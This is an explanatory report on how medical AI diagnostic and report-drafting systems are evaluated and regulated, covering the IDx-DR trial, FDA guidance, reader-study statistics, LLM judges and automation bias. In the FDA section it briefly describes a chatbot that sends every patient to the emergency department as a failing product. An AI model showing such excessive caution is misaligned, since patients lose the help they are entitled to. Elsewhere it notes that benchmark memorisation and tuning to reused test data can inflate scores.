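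The result still depends on a reference standard. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes and summarizes FDA's device records, describes a study in which AI assistance raised readers' average AUC by 0.048 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.066). The reference was the consensus of three endodontists, dentists who specialize in the inside of the tooth. Because the readers face the same reference with and without AI, some, but not all, of its errors cancel out of the comparison. In Huh and colleagues' lung cancer study, scoring against a panel's vote hid more than half of the AI's benefit.

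### Why the statistics must count readers as well as cases

A reader study draws two samples, one of patients and one of readers. Either could be unrepresentative. The test set might happen to contain many cases on which the AI is helpful, or the study might happen to recruit readers who benefit from it unusually often. The biostatisticians Nancy Obuchowski and Howard Rockette published a widely used method of allowing for both in 1995. For a comparison of reading with and without AI, their calculation comes down to:

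variance of the average gain = S² / J + C

J is the number of readers, and S² is the variance of their individual gains in AUC. C is the covariance between two readers' gains that arises because they read the same cases. If the sample of cases favours the AI, all the readers' gains rise together, and adding readers does not average this away. Statisticians can estimate C by recalculating each reader's AUC with a different case left out each time.

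Here is an invented study with five readers.

| Reader | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.83 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.85 | +0.01 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.02 |

The average gain is 0.036. Suppose the choice of cases alone gives each reader's gain a variance of 0.0004, with a covariance of 0.0001 between any two readers' gains. An analyst who ignores the variation between readers would calculate the variance of the average as 0.0004/5 + (4/5) × 0.0001 = 0.00016. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.013, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.011 to 0.061. The AI appears to help, with p = 0.004.

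But the five gains differ far more than the choice of cases can explain. Their variance, S², is 0.00213, so the correct variance of the average gain is 0.00213/5 + 0.0001 = 0.00053 and the standard error is 0.023. Allowing also for the small number of readers, the interval runs from −0.020 to 0.092 and p is about 0.17. The first analysis supports a claim about only these five readers. A regulator needs to know whether the product will help the radiologists who buy it, and the study is inconclusive on that.

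Collecting more images would hardly help, because if the readers' gains stayed the same, even an unlimited number of cases would leave an interval that included zero. Twenty readers with the same average gain and spread would give an interval from about 0.007 to 0.065, which excludes zero. Companies have an incentive to skimp on readers, since radiologists' time costs more than stored images.

### The IDx-DR trial

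The clearest numerical pass mark in diagnostic AI comes from IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and tells a primary care clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No clinician interprets the images, so there is no reader to study. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care sites in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.

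The system had to detect "more than mild" disease, which included swelling of the macula, the central part of the retina. For the reference standard, certified photographers took a second set of images, which were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the AI's output, and the majority decided each grade. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept the manufacturer away from it until the data were final.

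| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Level assumed when planning the trial | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The first two rows are easy to confuse, and published accounts of the trial do not always distinguish them. The trial tested whether sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and it could succeed only if both were. The planners used the higher figures to work out how many patients they needed. If the true sensitivity was 85%, a trial with 149 diseased patients would have at least an 85% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 75%.

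In their abstract, however, Abràmoff and colleagues call 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity "superiority endpoints" and report that the system exceeded them. FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the same figures as performance thresholds. The measured sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity was above 85%. The system found 173 of 198 diseased patients and would have needed to find about 179 to show this, while about 161 would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. The distinction doesn't matter for specificity, because the whole confidence interval lies above 82.5%.

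The reference standard was stricter than in many studies. An almost identical version of the system had scored 97% in an earlier laboratory test, where experts set the reference from the same images the AI used. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the new trial's better photographs, which could show the Wisconsin readers disease that the AI's images did not.

The reading centre missed some cases. The trial also scanned each retina with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures its thickness, and found swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. From the photographs, the readers had identified only 6 of them, while the AI flagged 16. When the researchers added the OCT results to the reference, the AI's sensitivity was 85.9%. The reading centre also settled its grades by majority vote, which can miss cases that discussion would bring out, as Krause and colleagues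 found for the same disease.

Digital Diagnostics' *What is a reference standard?* gives the manufacturer's case for the Wisconsin centre. The centre's founder helped to develop the grading scale, which researchers had linked to patients' outcomes. A new outcome study would mean leaving people's retinopathy untreated to see who lost vision, so the company regards the scale as the best ethical substitute. It also argues that an independent centre prevents companies from choosing a reference that makes their product look good. This is a good argument, although the company benefits from it.

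### Where the numbers came from

Abràmoff and colleagues write that the goals reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", so they depended partly on how many patients IDx, the manufacturer, expected to recruit. IDx paid for the trial, and the authors designed it with advice from FDA on the endpoints, statistical tests and study design. They describe sensitivity as the measure of patient safety, but they do not derive 75% or 85% from the harm a missed case does.

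There is a reasonable case for a pass mark at about that level. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading scale. They also report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. If 50 of 100 people with the disease saw an ophthalmologist who found 73% of their cases, about 37 people would be diagnosed. A system that tested all 100 in primary care with 87% sensitivity would find 87. The system in the trial also flagged every patient with the more severe grades of retinopathy, so the patients it missed were mostly at less immediate risk.

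However, the ophthalmologists in those studies examined different patients, and some of the 50 who would have gone to a specialist may stay home after a reassuring result. Other people could weigh these factors differently and reach a different number.

AEYE-DS, a competing system that FDA cleared in 2022, had different performance goals from IDx-DR, although both belong to the same regulatory class. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the goals were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, a system performing exactly at IDx-DR's published thresholds would miss 30 cases and wrongly refer 140 healthy people. A system performing exactly at AEYE-DS's goals would miss 36 and wrongly refer 104. Whether 36 fewer needless referrals justify six more missed cases depends on how much harm a delay does and how busy the local eye clinics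 are.

When FDA authorized IDx-DR, it wrote special controls, which are rules that every later product of the type must follow. These rules require companies to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, and to test how much results vary with the user and the camera, but they set no minimum for any of these.

### What FDA asks about the reference standard

FDA's main advice on reader studies is its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images. The agency first issued it in 2012, and the current version is final. According to DiMe's summary, companies should compare aided with unaided reading, fix their hypotheses and statistical methods beforehand, and rigorously define the "truthing process", which is how they establish the reference standard. The advice leaves room for judgment, and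 in early 2024 the consultancy Innolitics still saw significant variation in what FDA expected of clinical studies, according to its *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022). Years earlier, an FDA advisory panel had concluded that some new or modified detection tools might need no clinical study, according to The Gray Sheet's *No Clinical Data Needed For Some Computer-Aided Detection Devices*.

The January 2025 draft applies to AI-enabled devices of every kind and goes into more detail. FDA defines a reference standard there as the "best available representative truth" about each patient, and asks companies to describe how uncertain it is. They should also explain what they did when it gave an equivocal answer or none. If clinicians set the reference, the company should report:

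- how many there were and what qualifications they had
- what information they saw, and what grading instructions they followed
- whether they worked without knowledge of one another's answers and the AI's output
- how the company combined their answers, and how much they disagreed

FDA also wants the company to assess whether that disagreement falls within commonly accepted limits for the task. It generally expects test data to come from different sites than the training data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

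These requests would expose most weaknesses in expert panels, including a lack of blinding and discarded cases, but they mainly concern disclosure. FDA sets no minimum number of experts and no general limit on how much they may disagree, so a company could fully describe a mediocre panel and leave the reviewers to decide whether it was good enough.

A study can also lose hard cases in a subtler way, because many systems reject images they classify as poor quality. FDA's draft describes two hypothetical skin apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs. That app may score better simply because it has rejected difficult cases along with blurred ones. FDA recommends recalculating the results as if the system had got every rejected case wrong.

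The IDx-DR trial shows how much this can matter. The system rejected the images of 33 people whom the reading centre had graded, and 10 of them had the disease. If these 10 count as missed, sensitivity falls from 87% to 83%. But the product's instructions are to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If all 33 count as referrals, sensitivity is 88% and specificity is 86%. The reading centre gave no grade for another 40 people. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the AI had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity was 80.7%. The lower end of the confidence interval was 76.7%, still above the 75% that the trial had to rule out.

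FDA had not finalized the draft by late November 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources permitted. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. (FDA is handling generative AI separately and issued a discussion paper on it in August 2026.) Even final guidance is only advice, and companies may take another approach that satisfies the law.

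### Clearance by equivalence

Most companies take the 510(k) route, so they do not have to set a pass mark from scratch. They show that their product is equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate, which need not use AI. According to the 2025 draft, an AI product can be equivalent to one without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

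IDx-DR had no predicate, so it went through the De Novo route. Its authorization in 2018 made it a possible predicate for later retinal systems. FDA cleared one later version without new clinical data, after the company supplied software and usability tests and referred to the original trial. For version 2.3, cleared in June 2022, the company ran the new software on data from the same trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* reports a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%.

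Reusing the same patients' data saves time and spares patients another trial, and in this case it also let developers test later versions against a good reference standard. But each time developers learn how a version performed on those patients, they may tune the next version to them, even unintentionally. A new version could then score higher without getting better at detecting disease in anyone else.

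Critics of the route worry most about chains that start from a weak study. Suppose a company validates a lung cancer detector against a panel reading X-rays, and the panel misses a third of the cancers, as the experts in Huh and colleagues' study did. A second company tests its product against a similar panel, gets similar figures and obtains clearance as an equivalent. A third company then uses the second product as its predicate. Each comparison may be sound, yet none would reveal the cancers that all the panels missed. Performance can also fall with each new product. If the first product has a sensitivity of 90% and each successor is allowed to be 3 percentage points worse than its predicate, the fourth successor could have a sensitivity of 78%.

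In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine made a broader version of this criticism. It concluded that the 510(k) route was not designed to establish whether devices were safe and effective, because many of the earliest predicates had never been systematically assessed. According to RAPS, FDA nonetheless decided to move some computer-aided detection software to this route from premarket approval, the most demanding route. The agency justified the decision partly by the lower burden on industry and quicker access for patients.

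A company that claims equivalence may still run a new study. The makers of AEYE-DS did, with a reading centre as the reference. The device's sensitivity was 93%, but only 57 of the patients in the main analysis had the disease, so the confidence interval starts at about 83%, barely above the goal. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) have since reported three such studies, with more than 1,200 patients in all, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The maker of IDx-DR also ran a new trial, at eight primary care sites, when it switched to a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the design, on which FDA again advised.

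Retinal screening is better documented than most of the field. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices that FDA had authorized by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Only 41 of those studies were identified as prospective, meaning that researchers recruited patients and then tested the device on them, and 12 were randomized. A retrospective study on stored images can be adequate for a simple measuring tool, and public summaries leave out much of what companies send to FDA. Still, a hospital will often find little public information about how a product's reference standard was set.

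### The European route

Under the European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, most software that provides information for diagnosis must be assessed by an organization called a notified body, rather than by a central agency like FDA. National authorities designate these bodies, many of which are private companies, and the manufacturer hires one to examine its product. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews its technical and clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

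European law, like US law, sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The manufacturer must specify and justify how much clinical evidence is sufficient, and the notified body decides whether it agrees. A manufacturer can rely on data from an equivalent device, but it must show that the two devices have similar technical, biological and clinical characteristics. It must also have sufficient access to the other device's data, which can be hard to get from a competitor. Notified bodies do not normally publish their assessments of diagnostic software, so outsiders can seldom learn what pass mark a European product had to meet or whose judgments were used as the right answers.

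## Judging draft reports and open-ended diagnoses

The IDx-DR trial could have pass marks because the system gave only two answers, refer or don't refer. Software that drafts radiology reports returns several sentences, and a chatbot for doctors may return a list of possible diagnoses with advice on what to do next. Two radiologists who see the same things on an X-ray will seldom describe them in the same words, so a draft can differ from the reference report and still be right. It can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Errors also vary in severity, from harmless to potentially fatal.

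Here is an invented chest X-ray report next to an AI draft.

| Radiologist's report | AI draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. | A little fluid around the left lung. | Harmless |
| Small right pneumothorax. | No right pneumothorax. | Serious |
| Atelectasis at the left base. | Possible pneumonia at the left base. | Arguable |
| Heart size normal. | Heart size normal. | None |

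The draft is right about the effusion, if a little informal. Missing the pneumothorax is serious because even a small one can expand dangerously if the patient goes on a ventilator. Either reading of the left base could be right, since atelectasis and pneumonia can look alike, and a doctor who knows that the patient has a fever may prefer the draft.

If the draft had left out the pneumothorax instead of denying it, the doctor would probably have assumed there wasn't one. But no report lists every disease the patient does not have, so anyone scoring reports needs a rule for when leaving out a disease counts as denying it.

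### Scoring by words and by findings

The cheapest scores measure text overlap. BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers devised for machine translation and summaries, count the words or short phrases that a draft shares with a reference. A simple version is:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the draft + words in the reference)

The harmless sentence about fluid shares only the word "left" with the radiologist's version, so it scores 2 × 1/11, or 18%. The sentence reporting no pneumothorax shares two words out of three and scores 67%. The arguable sentence scores 73%. A developer who tuned a system to this measure would gain more from copying the radiologist's phrasing than from finding the collapsed lung. Newer measures compare the meaning of words instead of their spelling, so they can match "fluid around the lung" with "effusion", but changing "small" to "no" may still lower a draft's score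 very little.

Another approach is to have a program extract the findings recorded as present in each report and compare the two lists, often with the F1 score. The radiologist's list has effusion, pneumothorax and atelectasis. The draft's list has effusion, plus pneumonia if "possible" counts as present. With pneumonia included, there is one match, one false finding and two misses, for an F1 of 2/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.40. If "possible" counts as absent, F1 is 0.50.

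This follows a radiologist's judgment more closely than word overlap does, because it doesn't penalize different wording and it counts a denied pneumothorax as a miss. But it gives every finding the same weight. A draft that caught the pneumothorax and missed the small effusion would also score 0.40, though most radiologists would much rather sign that one. Simple versions also ignore size and position, so they wouldn't penalize a draft that put the pneumothorax on the wrong side.

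### Counting the errors that matter

To take harm into account, researchers can ask radiologists to go through each draft and mark its errors. A common scheme has separate categories for false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity and mistaken comparisons with earlier images, and the radiologist also decides whether each error is clinically significant. A score called GREEN, for which a language model does the counting, turns the counts into a single number:

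score = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

The example has two matches, the effusion and the normal heart, and one error that everyone would call significant. If the radiologist accepts the arguable sentence, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. If she counts it as two more significant errors, a missed atelectasis and a false pneumonia, the score is 2/5, or 0.40. The method measures the right thing, but experts can now disagree about which errors are significant as well as about the diagnosis.

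Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which has a product to sell, ran the largest recent exercise of this kind. Its *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes an internal study of 237,905 CT and X-ray exams that radiologists had originally read without AI. The company's models drafted new observations for each exam. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the draft, the original report or both contained a finding, without knowing which source each finding came from. Across 50 conditions, the drafts added an average of about 40% more confirmed findings. For pneumothorax on chest X-rays the figure was 46.5%, which seems to mean that the models found another 46 or 47 cases for every 100 the radiologists had reported.

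Hiding the source was a good precaution, since reviewers may judge a machine more harshly than a colleague, or the reverse. But this study, like the Welsh biopsy study, has no way to measure what the AI and the original report both missed. The 40% also leaves out findings that the radiologists reported and the models did not. Mosaic covers those separately. Its preliminary result is that clinically significant errors were about as common in the drafts as in the original reports, or less common.

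### Language models as judges

Having radiologists mark every draft is too expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. They give it the draft and either a reference report or a list of criteria written by doctors, and it classifies the draft as acceptable or unacceptable.

The best evidence on how well this works comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, most of them not about images, that OpenAI published in 2025. Doctors wrote the criteria for marking the AI's answers, and the judge was GPT-4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the judge's verdicts matched the physicians' with a macro F1 of 0.709. (Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "criterion met" and "not met". Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, but a judge that always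 chose it would have a macro F1 of only 0.44.) When the benchmark's developers compared physicians with one another, macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic. A 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, had a similar result, with a jury of language models scoring 0.47 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and clinicians compared with one another scoring 0.43.

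A model can agree with doctors about as well as they agree with each other, which makes it a plausible stand-in for one doctor but not necessarily a good instrument for measuring rare errors. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 2% of 10,000 drafts, and a model judging them catches 90% of those 200 drafts but wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800. The judge classifies about 96.9% of the drafts correctly, yet it flags 474, more than twice the number that contain serious errors. Researchers can correct for this if radiologists have checked enough of the judge's work to establish both error rates.

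A judge given only text will also mark a real nodule as a false finding if the radiologist overlooked it. If Mosaic's figures are even roughly right, this would happen often.

### When clinicians compare reports

An alternative to counting errors is to show clinicians several versions of a report, without saying who or what wrote them, and ask which they prefer. Their preferences reflect qualities that error counts leave out, such as clarity and length. But the results depend heavily on who is asked, as a study at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida found.

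Radiologists and oncologists there rated impressions, the short summaries at the end of a report, for 200 CT scans of cancer patients. Radiologists had written some of the impressions, a model trained on the hospital's own reports had written others, and a general-purpose language model had written the rest. Rad AI (2026), a company that sells such software and took part in the study, reports that the radiologists preferred concise summaries and consistently marked down the general-purpose model, mostly for length and usability. The oncologists were more receptive to longer, more explanatory text. Both preferences were reasonable, because an oncologist has to plan treatment from the impression and may want reasoning that a radiologist considers clutter.

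A hospital that let only its radiologists choose could therefore end up with reports that suit radiologists better than the people who use them. Trevor Rose, a radiologist at Moffitt, said opinions of quality could differ even within a specialty.

The clinicians also rated the risk of harm from 1 (none or minimal) to 3, and the average for each type of impression fell between about 1.0 and 1.2. A hospital would want to know how many impressions received each score, because an average of 1.1 across 200 impressions could mean that 20 scored 2 and the rest scored 1, or that 10 scored 3 and the rest scored 1.

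### Why physicians grade the same answer differently

Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether clearer criteria or more careful graders would resolve clinicians' disagreements about what makes a good answer. They used 60,896 HealthBench grades from 186 physicians. Each grade was a yes-or-no decision on whether an AI answer met one of 34 criteria. Most answers had two graders for each criterion, and the graders disagreed 22.5% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide up the variation in the grades.

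| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which criterion the physician was applying | 15.8% |
| Which physician was grading | 2.4% |
| Left over | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few of them were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas call the 81.8% "case-level", but their model has no separate term for the case, so the figure covers all the variance that the criterion and the physician did not explain. That includes differences between answers on which physicians agree. If two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, the difference between the two answers still counts towards the 81.8%. The published figures allow a rough split. With two graders, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and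 the total variance is 0.18. On that basis, a little under 60 of the 82 points come from physicians grading the same answer differently, and the rest come from differences between answers on which they agree.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the disagreement, and that specialty made little difference. A program that predicted disagreement from features such as answer length had an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. An evaluator therefore can't easily pick out the contested answers beforehand and send only those to a larger panel.

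Missing information had the clearest effect on disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty alone therefore made almost no difference, which is surprising given how often specialists disagree about borderline biopsies. Perhaps physicians who don't know the right diagnosis can still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

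Test designers can act on this by giving graders a fuller history, but the gain may be modest because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the disagreement. No physician graded the same answer twice, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

### FDA's proposal to examine AI like a doctor

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how it might evaluate products like these. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it leaves open whether FDA would need new legal powers. FDA asked 26 questions and took comments until October 19. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, it received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice.

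FDA starts with risk, which it would assess by what the software does and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The software might offer information, direct the user to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information. When no clinician is involved, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

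The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the same output may carry more risk if it goes to a patient instead of a professional, or to a generalist instead of a specialist, because the patient or generalist is less able to check it. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not change the fact that it is an instruction.

A draft X-ray report is hard to place on this grid. On the activity axis it looks fairly safe, since it goes to a radiologist who has the image and can correct any errors they notice. But a single draft may cover both an old rib fracture, where a mistake hardly matters, and a pneumothorax, where it could be fatal. More generally, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA does not say how much evidence it would want for each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to the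 three existing risk classes for devices under US law.

For evidence, FDA suggests a "competency-based" approach, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The software would first go through benchmarking, a large set of tests without patients. These cover ten abilities, which Innolitics lists in four groups:

- safety, such as recognizing an emergency, staying within the product's intended role and admitting uncertainty
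- clinical proficiency, such as applying current guidelines, asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses
- generalizability, meaning steady performance across repeated runs, rewordings and different groups of patients
- for software that carries out tasks by itself, planning safely and stopping for human approval before irreversible steps

Excessive caution would also count against a product, so a chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would fail even though it would never miss a heart attack.

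The next stage is clinical confirmation, which corresponds to a doctor's supervised practice. FDA describes five methods, from least to most rigorous: running the software on past patients' records, running it in a working hospital with its output hidden from staff, having trained actors play patients, having clinicians judge the output on real cases, and conducting a prospective study. FDA says that not every product would need a prospective study. The company would test the finished product, with its instructions, safeguards and screen design, because a language model's own scores are little guide to a product built on it.

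FDA also has to decide what counts as good enough when there is no single right answer. It suggests comparing the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". In some cases it might compare a clinician using the software with the care patients would otherwise get, which could be a specialist's opinion after a long delay. The choice of comparison could decide whether a product passes. Software that reads chest X-rays as well as the median general radiologist would improve care at a clinic that waits a week for its reports, but worsen it at a hospital with its own chest specialists.

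Graders, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Because this requirement covers language models, Innolitics infers that FDA would accept them as judges. Innolitics has campaigned for this since 2024 and sells help with such submissions. It proposes that radiologists and engineers audit the judge, and expects them to accept more than 95% of its decisions. The judge in the earlier example would pass that audit even though it would double the apparent rate of serious errors.

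### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

An exam can test a doctor on only a small part of medicine, and FDA reasons that nobody can test generative software on every possible input either. But examiners can assume that a doctor has spent years with patients, will notice if an X-ray belongs to someone else, and will ask what a question means if it makes no sense. A model may pass the hard questions and then fail at something so basic that no examiner thought to include it.

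A few good answers do not predict much, even for doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the variation in errors came from the individual question. Examinations make up for this by including many questions, and doctors also train under supervision for years before working alone.

Examiners also assume that candidates have not seen the questions, but a language model's training text may include public benchmarks, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. The FDA acknowledges this problem and asks whether outside organizations could keep test sets secret.

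A product built on another company's language model may change after it passes its tests, because the supplier can update the model without the device maker's involvement. FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks after such changes. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitored their products closely afterwards.

Doctors also differ from one another, which limits the harm any one of them can do. If one radiologist in twenty tends to overlook a certain kind of fracture, most patients with that fracture will have their scans read by one of the other nineteen. A model with the same weakness puts every such patient at risk in every hospital that uses it. Comparing the model with the median clinician might not reveal this, because the model's overall error rate could be no higher.

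In other ways, software is easier to examine than a person, because a company can run the same version on 10,000 cases and repeat each one to see whether the answer changes. A system that makes no serious errors in 300 drafts could still have a true error rate of about 1%, but no serious errors in 10,000 drafts would lower that limit to about 0.03%. Someone still has to grade all those drafts, so the examination's reliability depends on how well the judge grades them.

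Critics of the paper have focused on the word "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, asks FDA to test defined tasks instead, because a competency score might imply a general, human-like ability that the software lacks. The objection is sensible, but the ten abilities are already fairly specific, and FDA would choose among them according to the product's intended use.

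In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation. The more basic gap she finds is that FDA does not explain how to specify what software with variable output has to do, even though acceptance criteria should follow from that specification. For a drafting tool, the specification would have to state which findings a report must always mention, when an unmentioned finding should be taken as absent, and which differences are harmless. Radiologists would have to agree on these before testing could begin.

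### Products waiting for authorization

No product that drafts radiology reports from images has FDA authorization yet. After the discussion paper appeared, a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not authorized any generative AI device. But Innolitics counts UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a device that uses a language model. The two sources may be using different definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational front end to a fixed medical protocol. UpDoc follows up with patients between visits and does not interpret images.

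Several drafting tools have FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which the agency gives to promising products for serious conditions. The designation brings closer contact with reviewers and faster review, but it is not a clearance, and a company can get it before proving that its product works. Cognita, which developed the models in Mosaic's study, received the designation for its chest X-ray model in March 2026. Radiologists at an affiliated practice use the company's models under a research protocol.

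Aidoc (2026) announced a designation in June for First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text. The product covers a broad range of findings, but the designation applies to only four life-threatening ones. Harrison.ai followed in November with a tool that also uses earlier images and the patient's history. Both companies say that their products are investigational and that FDA has not cleared them.

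The company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), reports that radiologists in a pilot study took 49% less time to finish their reports when they saw a draft (95% confidence interval, 43% to 54%). In internal tests on 14 urgent or important findings, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The announcement does not include the number of abnormalities the drafts missed or invented, which a hospital would need to judge the time savings. Harrison.ai also reports that only 16% of devices with a breakthrough designation have received marketing authorization, although two of its own four have.

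## How well clinicians catch AI errors before signing

Companies that make drafting tools expect a radiologist to correct each draft before it enters the patient's record. In this step, called sign-off, a clinician reviews and formally accepts a result before anyone acts on it. The reviewing clinician works like a second diagnostic test that looks for errors instead of disease. Her catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that she corrects, and her spoil rate is the share of its correct results that she changes to wrong ones.

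errors after sign-off = wrong results × (1 − catch rate) + correct results × spoil rate

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 results, of which 500 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 200, but if she also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,500 correct results, she adds 95 new errors, for a total of 295. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors and wrongly changes as many correct results leaves a total of 495, almost as many as if no one had reviewed them.

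| Wrong before review | Catch rate | Caught | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 300 | 95 | 295 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 95 | 495 |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 99 | 139 |

In the last row, the AI makes only 100 errors. The reviewer is as good as the one in the first row, but she adds more errors than she removes because there are fewer errors to catch and just as many correct results to spoil. Review reduces the total number of errors only if the catch rate exceeds the spoil rate multiplied by the ratio of correct to wrong results. This threshold is 19% for the AI with 500 errors and 99% for the AI with 100.

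The formula counts all errors equally, but a hospital would not. Catching one missed brain haemorrhage may be worth dozens of unnecessary follow-up scans. The formula also assumes that someone can tell whether a clinician's change corrected the AI's result or spoiled it, which is a matter of opinion for borderline findings.

### Radiologists shown wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 suggestions were wrong.

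| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped readers resist wrong suggestions, especially ones that were too alarming, but even the very experienced readers gave the right grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

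If 500 of 10,000 results were wrong, putting their figures into the formula shows that they would leave about 270 uncorrected and change about 1,680 of the correct ones, so sign-off would nearly quadruple the number of errors. But radiologists often differ by one BI-RADS grade, so many of those 1,680 changes would be ordinary differences of opinion, which count as errors only because the study had to treat one grade as right.

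The review *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying the percentages to practice, because the system was simulated and was wrong on 30% of the main set. Real products make fewer errors, but a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct answers in a row may be less watchful. The table also compares mammograms that had right suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones, so some of the gap comes from the help the right suggestions gave.

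*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers checked the same 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms (bulges in the artery wall), with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal when working alone, but only 7 when they could see the AI's marks. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

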